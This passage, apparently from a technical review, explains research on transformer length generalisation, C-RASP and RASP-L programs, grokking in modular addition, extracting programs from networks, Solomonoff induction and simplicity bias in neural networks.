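| Copying, all tokens different | Yes | Perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copying, only two different tokens | No | Fails |
| Addition without hints | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Addition with hints, first digit first | Only a much longer one | No generalisation to 50 digits |
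| Addition with hints, last digit first | Yes | Most runs perfect at 50 digits after training beyond 40 |
| Parity, answer only | No | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity with hints and a running tally | Yes | All runs perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |

On random pairs of numbers, addition worked with the hints in both the usual and the reverse digit order. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits, so most carries stop almost at once. A transformer trained on such pairs can succeed with a rule that looks only a few digits ahead. When Zhou and colleagues included many long carries in the training data, that rule no longer fitted the data, and addition in the usual order also extended to the hardest cases.

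These experiments support the conjecture partly by confirming predictions about the effect of changing the format, which is better evidence than explaining known failures afterwards. The conjecture's weak point is the phrase "short program", because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the restrictions in RASP-L may look contrived, and they can't predict how far a network will generalise.

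### Choosing the simplest transformer that fits

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the conjecture precise enough for proofs by using a language called C-RASP. Its programs count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract these counts, and compare them. The following program checks whether brackets are balanced:

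```
depth  = count("(") - count(")")
errors = count(depth < 0)
accept = (errors == 0) and (depth == 0)
```

The first line gives the number of open brackets at each position, and the second counts the positions where a bracket has closed without having opened. A C-RASP program can also count the ones in a string, but Huang and colleagues proved that it can't tell whether that count is even. They also proved that it can't do addition or copy arbitrary strings. When any program of this kind processes the second half of the input, it can use only about log N bits about the first N symbols, and copying N arbitrary symbols requires far more bits.

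For each length n, their idealised learner takes all transformers that are right on every input up to length n/2 and picks one with nearly the lowest score. The score adds up the number of layers, the number of heads, the numerical precision, the sizes of the weights and a penalty on attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough.

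The proof is a counting argument. The program gives a solution whose score stays below some limit at every length, and only finitely many algorithms score that low. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs include all those lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

Ordinary training doesn't minimise this score or cover every input up to some length, but the language still predicts the results of such training well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 standard test languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the test languages and proved that the other 4 have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings in all 13 test languages that have programs, and in none of the others.

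All 17 are regular languages, meaning a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time, can recognise them. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, have since found an efficient test for whether any given regular language has a C-RASP program. Strings made by repeating "ab" and "bbaa" look much like strings made by repeating "ab" and "aabb", but transformers extend to longer inputs far better on one of these languages than on the other.

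### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success from some length onwards but does not specify that length. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for a formula for the length needed. Their learner is given the right answer for every input up to some length and picks the simplest program that fits. For automata with at most c states, inputs up to length 2c − 2 are enough to identify the target. Parity needs two states, so an automaton learner can identify it from strings of at most two bits, while transformers trained on much longer strings fail to compute it on strings longer than those in training.

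For C-RASP programs with one layer of counting, Chen and colleagues proved that the required length grows at most like T², where T limits the size of the program's constants. For a restricted class with two layers, it grows at most like T raised to a power proportional to the number of attention heads. They left open whether a formula exists for C-RASP in general.

Whether a formula can give a training length sufficient for generalisation depends on whether an algorithm can decide if two programs are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer on every input. If two programs first disagree on a string of length 1,001, no learner can distinguish them using only strings of up to 1,000 symbols. To guarantee generalisation for all programs up to a given size, the training length must therefore reach the first disagreement between every pair of non-equivalent programs. A formula for this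 length would make it possible to test any two programs for equivalence by running both on every string up to that length. So if no algorithm can decide equivalence, no such formula exists.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, even when the programs have only two layers. The proof uses C-RASP programs that check whole-number solutions to polynomial equations. A string represents a value of x by containing that many x's. To check x + y = z, the program compares counts. To check x × y = z, it requires one block of z's for every y and checks by counting that each block is as long as the number of x's. The program accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution, so if the equation has no solution, the program is equivalent to one that rejects everything.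 An algorithm for equivalence would therefore decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' formula for two layers, because their restricted programs can't include constants in comparisons, such as "at most 4 more a's than b's". The result is about the worst case among all programs of a given size, where the required length of training inputs grows faster than any computable function. For any single C-RASP program some finite length is enough, and for majority it is short.

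A formula for the required length does exist for programs that count only up to fixed thresholds and never subtract. Yang and colleagues show that these programs correspond to transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention, as real hardware does. The required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and for some programs it is exponential. For example, a program that accepts only the string of 1,000,000 a's can store that number in 20 bits, but only a string of that length distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything.

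Yang and colleagues suggest that these results help explain why length generalisation always breaks down eventually in experiments. This explanation seems plausible for programs with large constants, but a more direct reason for parity is that no C-RASP program computes it.

### Writing down intermediate steps

Parity becomes much easier if the transformer writes a running tally. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the input is. Hahn and Rofin found that with the tally, solutions were no longer fragile even at lengths of around 300. The written steps supply the loop that RASP-L lacks, because the network runs once for each token it writes and can read its earlier output. Looped transformers have a loop built in. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that running this loop more times for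 longer inputs improved results on copying, parity and addition.

Some ways of writing out the steps hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to find the most common token in a sequence, using natural-looking intermediate steps that no short RASP-L program could produce. These transformers learned more slowly and did worse on longer inputs than transformers trained to answer directly.

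In principle, a transformer that writes intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that this power mostly disappears if the steps must also generalise to longer inputs. With a fixed vocabulary, C-RASP programs that write intermediate steps solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of a fixed depth. Transformers without intermediate steps are already limited to this class. For any problem outside it, the idealised learner keeps failing on test inputs that are sufficiently longer than the training inputs. Tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰, though this depends on an unproved conjecture.

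Simulating a Turing machine requires finding a particular cell of the tape and reading its latest value, and C-RASP has no general way to do either. Kraus and colleagues make cells findable by giving each one its own "signpost" token, much like the letters in the addition task. To make the latest value readable, the network records changes instead of values. If a cell started at 0 and the record contains "0 to 1" more often than "1 to 0" for that cell, its value is now 1, and C-RASP is well suited to comparing counts in this way. With an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length.

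The same idea gives a different way to write out parity. For 1101, the network writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are ones, and the last word is the answer. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 30 symbols. The transformers generalised reliably to 60 symbols with this format, but failed with a standard one. On the shuffling task, signposts alone extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved it further.

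Recording changes also helped three pretrained language models give the final value of a variable in code without writing any steps. They did much better when a comment beside each assignment gave the old and new values. These comments are easy to add, but Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that a record of changes can be hard to design for problems that don't obviously resemble the workings of a Turing machine.

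## Whether trained networks contain simple programs

A transformer that gives correct answers on inputs longer than those it was trained on behaves as if it were running a short RASP-L program. But we can't determine its mechanism from its answers alone, just as we couldn't use answers to distinguish the two ways of computing parity on 7 bits.

According to the program synthesis hypothesis, deep learning succeeds because training searches for simple procedures that account for the data. Such a procedure combines small steps, each of which uses only a few values. The hypothesis is about the procedure that training sets up within a fixed architecture, not the trivial sense in which every network is a program because a computer can run it. Similarly, the configuration files for a reconfigurable computer chip all have the same length, but one may set up a simple adder and leave most of the chip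 idle, while another uses every gate.

The hypothesis goes further than a simplicity bias, which concerns only the function a network learns. Gradient descent changes weights, so two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms can respond differently to further training.

Nobody has yet defined what a program is in a continuous space of weights. Someone could gradually turn the weights of a network that looks up answers into the weights of one that calculates them. The outputs would change smoothly, so no point would clearly mark the switch from one program to the other. Supporters hope that singular learning theory will help, because it describes how a network of fixed size can act like a smaller one.

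No one knows how gradient descent could find such programs either. There are more than 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and gradient descent only makes small changes to the current weights. It might succeed if learning simple programs led step by step to more complex ones, as it does for staircase functions. This can't be true of every short program, since parity is a counterexample.

### A network that adds on a circle

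Modular addition is the best-understood case of a network learning a procedure. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%. This delayed generalisation, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, is called grokking.

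Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does:

1. It places each number a at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It multiplies these values to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar formula for the sine. Subtracting 113 from the sum changes the angle by k full turns, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.
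3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up these scores for several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, the right answer's score of 1 is only slightly higher than the best wrong answer's, which is always 0.998. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.6, because the waves peak together only at the right answer.

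Several measurements agree with this account. The weights leading from the 512 hidden units to the answers had only ten important directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Most of the hidden units (433) responded mainly to a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

The most convincing tests removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the loss much worse, while deleting everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the hidden activity raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. A network that relied on stored answers would not depend so completely on five frequencies.

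Because the team knew the finished mechanism, they could also look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training data without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised and hardly used these frequencies. Between then and pass 9,400 it built the circular mechanism, although its loss on training and test data stayed almost flat. Over the next 4,600 passes it shed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only then.

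Weight decay seems to drive this change. The circular mechanism fits the training data with smaller weights than memorisation does, and the sum of squared weights fell as the network switched to it. Without weight decay or some other constraint on the weights, the networks never grokked this task, and with weaker weight decay they took much longer to do so. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

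*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete under weight decay. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with every additional training pair, while the generalising circuit does not. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network could also lose its ability to generalise, or acquire only part of it, and confirmed both effects in experiments.

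This is the clearest known case in which training replaced stored answers with a procedure. But weight decay favours procedures that work with small weights, and those may not be the shortest in any ordinary programming language. The network's procedure uses trigonometry, while modular addition takes one short line of Python. The learned procedure also works only for addition modulo 113.

### One function, two mechanisms

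Even for modular addition, a small change in the architecture can change how a network gets its answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. The "clock", their name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues described, has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it could only average the inputs, the network learned a different procedure, which they call the "pizza".

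The pizza procedure uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4, because both pairs add up to 6. 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network can find this line using only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

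The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. With only one circle left, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

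In the pizza procedure, the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are on the circle, while in the clock procedure it doesn't. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When the researchers varied the width of the networks and the strength of their attention, the networks switched sharply from one procedure to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure at once, and others learned procedures that did not use circles.

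Other researchers deny that these are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, relate both to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13, then finding the number below 91 that has both of the resulting remainders.

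A prime number such as 59 can't be split in this way, but networks do something similar. Each hidden unit responds to a group of answers close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus, and found that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all followed this pattern.

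In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the signals entering the hidden units formed the flat disc that the pizza procedure predicts, and two directions explained more than 99% of their variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the frequencies and how the network reads out its answer, but the multiplication in step 2 needs a different explanation.

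The dispute is partly about how much detail belongs in a description of a program. McCracken and colleagues point out that people would say two programs run the same algorithm if they use the same search method but store their data differently. The program synthesis hypothesis has no rule for choosing the level of detail, so it doesn't yet determine whether the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition count as one program or two.

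### Turning networks into code

If a network contains a simple program, we should be able to write that program down. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. Their method converts a trained network's memory into whole numbers and treats the network as a machine with a limited number of states. It then searches for short formulas that describe how the machine moves between states, and writes them as a Python program.

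The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. The language model GPT-4, which wrote programs without examining a trained network, solved 30, and the method solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Recurrent networks can learn all 62 tasks, so for the 30 tasks the method did not solve, it failed to extract a program from networks that had learned the task. Those networks may have used procedures that the method's formulas can't express, or no simple procedure at all.

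In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did something similar for small transformers trained in the standard way. They first rewrote the whole network as a program in a version of RASP. The program matches the network exactly if a simpler linear step can replace layer normalisation. It has a variable for every path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. They then deleted every part that had little effect on the output, and tried to replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "equal to" or "one position earlier".

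For finding the most common character in a string, the method converted a one-layer network into a program of 56 lines and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616 lines. It then reduced both programs to the same three-line procedure, which counts each character and outputs the one with the highest count. For copying a sequence without repeated tokens, the method recovered the procedure that Zhou and colleagues had proposed when they introduced RASP-L.

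Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted an extraction as successful if the short program matched the network's whole output on at least 90% of inputs.

| Kind of task | Result on longer inputs | Number of tasks | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | Did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
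| Formal language | Generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | Did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

This is the most direct evidence that ordinary training can produce transformers that run short programs, and it supports Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about length generalisation. Huang and colleagues could not shorten the other networks much even when they left layer normalisation in place, so the extraction method probably didn't fail on those networks only because layer normalisation was harder to replace in them.

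The extracted programs were not always as simple as they could have been. One task was to continue strings of nested brackets up to a maximum depth. For a depth of four, the network compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The networks for depths of two and twelve could have used the same procedure with a different depth limit, but they weighted opening and closing brackets unequally, which required more complicated versions of it.

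The tables of numbers left in a program can also need interpreting. In the list-sorting program, the researchers had to inspect one operation's inputs and outputs to see that it picked out the largest entry. The networks were small, and each learned only one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, though they think the model might contain short programs for particular tasks.

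Another approach is to train a model so that any program inside it is easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and removing them severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

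Forcing weights to zero may create the simplicity that researchers then find, so these results are weak evidence about what ordinary models contain. They do show that two models can predict text about equally well even though one uses far larger circuits. If the measured sizes reflect the real mechanisms, ordinary training doesn't find the smallest circuits that would predict about as well.

### Parallel shortcuts and partial rules

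A network can also contain a procedure that differs from the one that produced its training data. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that transformers can often get the same answers as a finite automaton with far fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. In the paper's experiments, gradient-based training found such solutions.

One way to save steps is to treat each symbol as a rule that maps each current state to the next. Two neighbouring rules combine into one, so combining them in pairs reduces 1,000 rules to one in ten rounds. Some automata allow even shallower methods, in which the number of layers doesn't depend on input length.

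The paper calls these methods shortcuts, but they can be correct on every input of the length they are built for, unlike shortcuts that only fit the training data. They are also programs, but they run in parallel. They are evidence against a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a network trained on the output of a short step-by-step program learns to run that same program.

It is harder to say whether language models do arithmetic with a simple program. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that several models add and subtract with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. For 47 + 35, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 80 and 89, and another the scores of answers ending in 2. Only 82 gets both increases, so the model can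 output it without either neuron computing the sum.

This resembles the overlapping groups of answers in modular addition, where no single frequency identifies the sum either. The main difference is that the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network cover every pair of numbers in the same way, so a short formula describes them all. A collection of unrelated rules needs a separate description for each rule and may not cover every pair. A language model's arithmetic could lie anywhere between these extremes.

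Later work found more shared structure in a language model. According to *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, handles several tasks about repeating cycles with one shared mechanism for addition in base 10, which uses just 28 neurons in one layer. The paper also describes 2024 work on two language tasks, working out which person a sentence refers to and naming the colour of an object. The circuits for these tasks shared 78% of their attention heads, and editing four of the shared heads corrected errors on one of the tasks. One would expect such reuse if models build procedures from common parts, but these circuits make up only a tiny fraction of a model.

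Accurate predictions don't show that a network has found the law behind the data. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict well. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The forces it output didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and different samples of data implied different laws. Newton's law is a short program that accounts for every orbit, so this result counts against the idea that training finds the shortest explanation. But a network can continue an ellipse without representing any force, so the transformer may have contained a simple procedure for orbits that didn't help it predict forces.

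Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested mechanism more directly by comparing networks that compute the same function, in this case drawing the same picture. People had evolved some of the networks on a website by choosing the pictures they liked over many generations. Kumar and colleagues trained the others by gradient descent to reproduce those pictures. In the evolved networks, changing one weight could alter a meaningful feature, such as how wide a skull's mouth opened. In the trained networks, information about each feature was scattered over many units and mixed with information about other features. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation.

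So a tidy mechanism for these pictures existed, but gradient descent didn't find it. The networks were tiny, and each had to reproduce only one picture, so a tidy mechanism had no advantage in training. Training on many related pictures might favour mechanisms with parts shared between pictures, as training on many pairs of numbers favoured the circular mechanism.

### Whether better tools would reveal the programs

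Supporters of the program synthesis hypothesis argue that researchers who find messy internals may be looking at the wrong level, since a program can be well organised without being visible in single neurons. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording illustrated the problem with a simulated microprocessor running old video games. They applied standard methods from neuroscience, such as disabling one transistor at a time, and found transistors that seemed essential to one game but not to the others. They learned almost nothing from this about how the processor works, although it was certainly running programs.

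The example shows that failing to find a program is weak evidence that none exists. But it gives no reason to think that a particular network contains one, and people could use the reply to dismiss any negative result. The reply is most convincing for large language models, because researchers can't check their tools on a comparable model whose program is known.

The reply is weaker when the same tools work on one network and fail on another. Huang and colleagues applied one method to transformers of similar size. It mostly succeeded on those that generalised to longer inputs and always failed on those that did not. Kumar and colleagues examined evolved and trained networks in the same way and found clear structure only in the evolved ones. In these cases the difference probably lies in the networks, though the tools may suit one kind of structure better than another.

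No experiment could prove that a network contains no short program, for the same reason that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity. But some results would make the hypothesis much less plausible. Researchers can already compile RASP programs into transformer weights, and they could disguise these programs by mixing the network's internal signals without changing its outputs. If a tool reliably recovered the disguised programs but found none in trained networks that generalised just as well, that would be good evidence that generalising doesn't require a simple program. The five formal languages on which Huang and colleagues' networks generalised but extraction failed would be natural test cases.

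An extracted program should also predict the network's mistakes. A program that matches the network's correct answers but not its errors may describe the function the network was meant to learn and miss the mechanism. The program should also predict the effects of interventions. If someone disables the part of the network that supposedly counts brackets, the network's answers should change as the program's would if its bracket-counting line were removed. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network has passed tests of this kind for its frequencies, but nobody has tested more than small parts of a language model in this way.

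### Language models and Solomonoff induction

Some researchers make the stronger claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of every program that fits the text so far, weighted by Solomonoff's prior. A network could contain many simple programs without weighing programs this way.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that the usual training objective doesn't lead to Solomonoff induction. The objective rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. The average loss is the data's own unpredictability, which no model can reduce, plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the data's. The best possible model therefore reproduces the data's probabilities exactly. The formula doesn't include program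 length, so if the training text came mostly from long programs, the best model would give more probability to what long programs produce.

The argument is correct about the objective, but the objective only partly determines the trained model. When many functions fit the training data equally well, the architecture, the starting weights and the path of gradient descent determine which one the network learns, and experiments have found simplicity biases in all three. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff induction. They conclude that low prediction loss doesn't show that it has, which is a more modest claim than the one in their title.

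Zenil and colleagues also discuss Wan and Mei's argument that reducing a language model's loss approximates Solomonoff's prior. Wan and Mei use a trained model to compress text, and treat the compressed text and the decompressor together as a program that prints the original. A better model gives shorter programs, which account for more of the text's probability under Solomonoff's prior. But this gives only a lower bound on that probability. Zenil and colleagues point out that a lower bound can rise without coming close to the true value, and that its closeness is only an assumption in a later version of Wan and Mei's argument.

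In one experiment, Zenil and colleagues picked 48 rules from a list of 11,250 and generated a sequence of bits from each. A small transformer trained on the first 16 bits of a sequence predicted the next 64 with 54% accuracy, little better than guessing. A predictor that averaged over all the listed rules consistent with the 16 bits was 75% accurate. Giving more weight to rules with shorter programs lowered its accuracy to 65%. The predictor's advantage over the transformer therefore came mostly from having a list that contained the right rule.

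They also tested 26 versions of existing language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. For comparison they used the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) code, a simple predictor that only counts how often each digit has occurred, ignoring their order. A mixture of predictors that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 always gives a sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the KT code gives it, so the mixture's total loss is at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits higher than the KT code's.

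None of the language models stayed within this limit on every sequence. On each model's worst 24-digit sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the KT code, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. On sequences of 256 digits, the three models closest to the limit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits behind, while three others kept falling further behind.

These results show that the models don't behave like a mixture with a weight of 0.10 on the KT code, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't require that weight. It gives each predictor a weight that depends on the length of its program, and a weight of 0.10 corresponds to a program of 3.32 bits. If the shortest program for the KT code takes 200 bits, a perfect Solomonoff predictor could fall up to 200 bits behind it. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have a larger limit on this gap than the one they tested. A gap that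 kept growing forever would rule out any limit, but 256 digits are too few to tell whether the gap keeps growing.

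## When the simplest fit is not the intended behaviour

A bias towards simple functions helps a network only when the intended rule is simpler than the other rules that fit the training data. Suppose the task is to tell white swans from bears in photographs. A rule based only on colour goes wrong only on polar bears, and it is easier to learn than a rule based on shape, which could be right almost every time. Colour is a shortcut here, a simple feature or rule that fits the training data but isn't the intended rule.

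### Networks that ignore a predictive feature

The swan example comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built artificial datasets to measure how strongly networks favour the simple feature. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. In their "linear" feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, which takes four thresholds.

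One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, and each feature determined the label by itself. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which removes its relation to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced every network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once left accuracy unchanged and confidence practically the same. The networks were able to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the researchers removed the linear feature. In another test, a network with 2,000 hidden units ignored 249 complex features and used a single simple one.

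The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy by using the digit and ignoring the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

In these datasets the simple feature was as reliable as the others, so ignoring the others did no harm on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature noisy, so that it gave no information about 10% of the examples and predictions based on it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The other features, now with seven bands each, still determined the label perfectly. The networks used only the noisy feature and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead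 of using a feature that predicted their labels. Trying many learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay didn't help.

Relying on a single feature also makes a network easy to fool, since an attacker needs to change only that feature. For the pictures of digits and vehicles, the most effective small change that worked on all images had 99.3% of its strength in the digit. Averaging several networks, or training them on deliberately altered examples, did not make them use the complex features.

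Shah and colleagues proved part of this for a network with one hidden layer and a dataset with one linear and one 3-slab feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define features more generally and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can perform worse on one group than another, even with balanced data, merely because that group's examples are more complex for the network.

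### What a feature costs in bits

If networks always chose the simplest feature, they would never learn to recognise shapes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the MDL principle to work out when a learner should switch to a more complex one. They count only the bits needed for the labels of N training examples, taking the inputs as known:

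total cost = length of the rule + N × average bits per label.

Encoding a label takes log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the rule gave that label. With two classes, a rule that is right 75% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 75% takes an average of 0.811 bits per label. Guessing takes one bit per label, and a rule that is always right and fully confident takes none.

Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to write down and is right 75% of the time, while a shape rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. The table gives the total number of bits needed with each rule.

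| Training examples | No rule | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 181 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 911 | 2,000 |
| 2,342 | 2,342 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,213 | 2,000 |

Below about 530 examples, the shortest description lists the labels as they are, which amounts to memorising them. From there to 2,342 examples, the colour rule gives the shortest description, and beyond that the shape rule does. The shape rule takes over when its savings on labels equal its extra length, at 1,900/0.811 = 2,342 examples.

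A more reliable shortcut lasts longer. If colour were right 95% of the time, encoding each label given its colour would take only 0.286 bits, and the switch would happen at about 6,600 examples. If colour were always right, as the handwritten digit was in Shah and colleagues' pictures, the switch would never happen, however much data of the same kind was added. Adding examples in which the shortcut fails can remove it.

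The calculation also suggests why the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments kept relying on the noisy feature. That feature left one label in ten undetermined, so specifying the remaining labels takes an average of 0.1 bits per example. A slab rule of 10,000 bits would beat guessing after 10,000 examples, but it would need about 100,000 to beat the noisy feature. A dataset can therefore be large enough for a network to learn a complex feature by itself, but far too small for that feature to displace a simple one. Shah and colleagues didn't measure their features in bits, so this is only a possible explanation.

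More data can also make a learner switch away from the intended rule. Suppose colour is now useless, and someone has mislabelled 15% of the examples, so the shape rule is right only 85% of the time. Each picture also contains marks that reveal where it came from. A 20,000-bit rule that memorises the marks could predict every label, including the wrong ones. Below about 5,100 examples, listing the labels takes the fewest bits, and from there to about 29,500, using the shape rule does. Beyond that, the learner switches to the marks, and it will fail on pictures from a new source.

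### Testing the switch points

Marty and colleagues tested both kinds of switch with small coloured pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to tell whether the digit was at least 5. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always agreed with the label, and colour agreed with it in 75% of the pictures.

In the second, half the pictures came from each of two sources. Red went with the label "at least 5" in one source and "less than 5" in the other, so colour alone did not predict the label. The last column of pixels in each picture held a watermark, which was one of 50 random patterns used only for that source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the source and then use the colour to get the label. The digit's shape gave the right label only 85% of the time.

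To predict the switch points, the researchers needed the length of each rule in bits. They trained networks on data with every feature except one shuffled, and recorded how the loss on new examples fell as the training set grew. The length of the rule is the loss above its final level, added up over all the examples. If the loss were 0.5 bits above its final level for the first 1,000 examples and 0.1 bits above it for the next 10,000, the rule would be 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 bits long.

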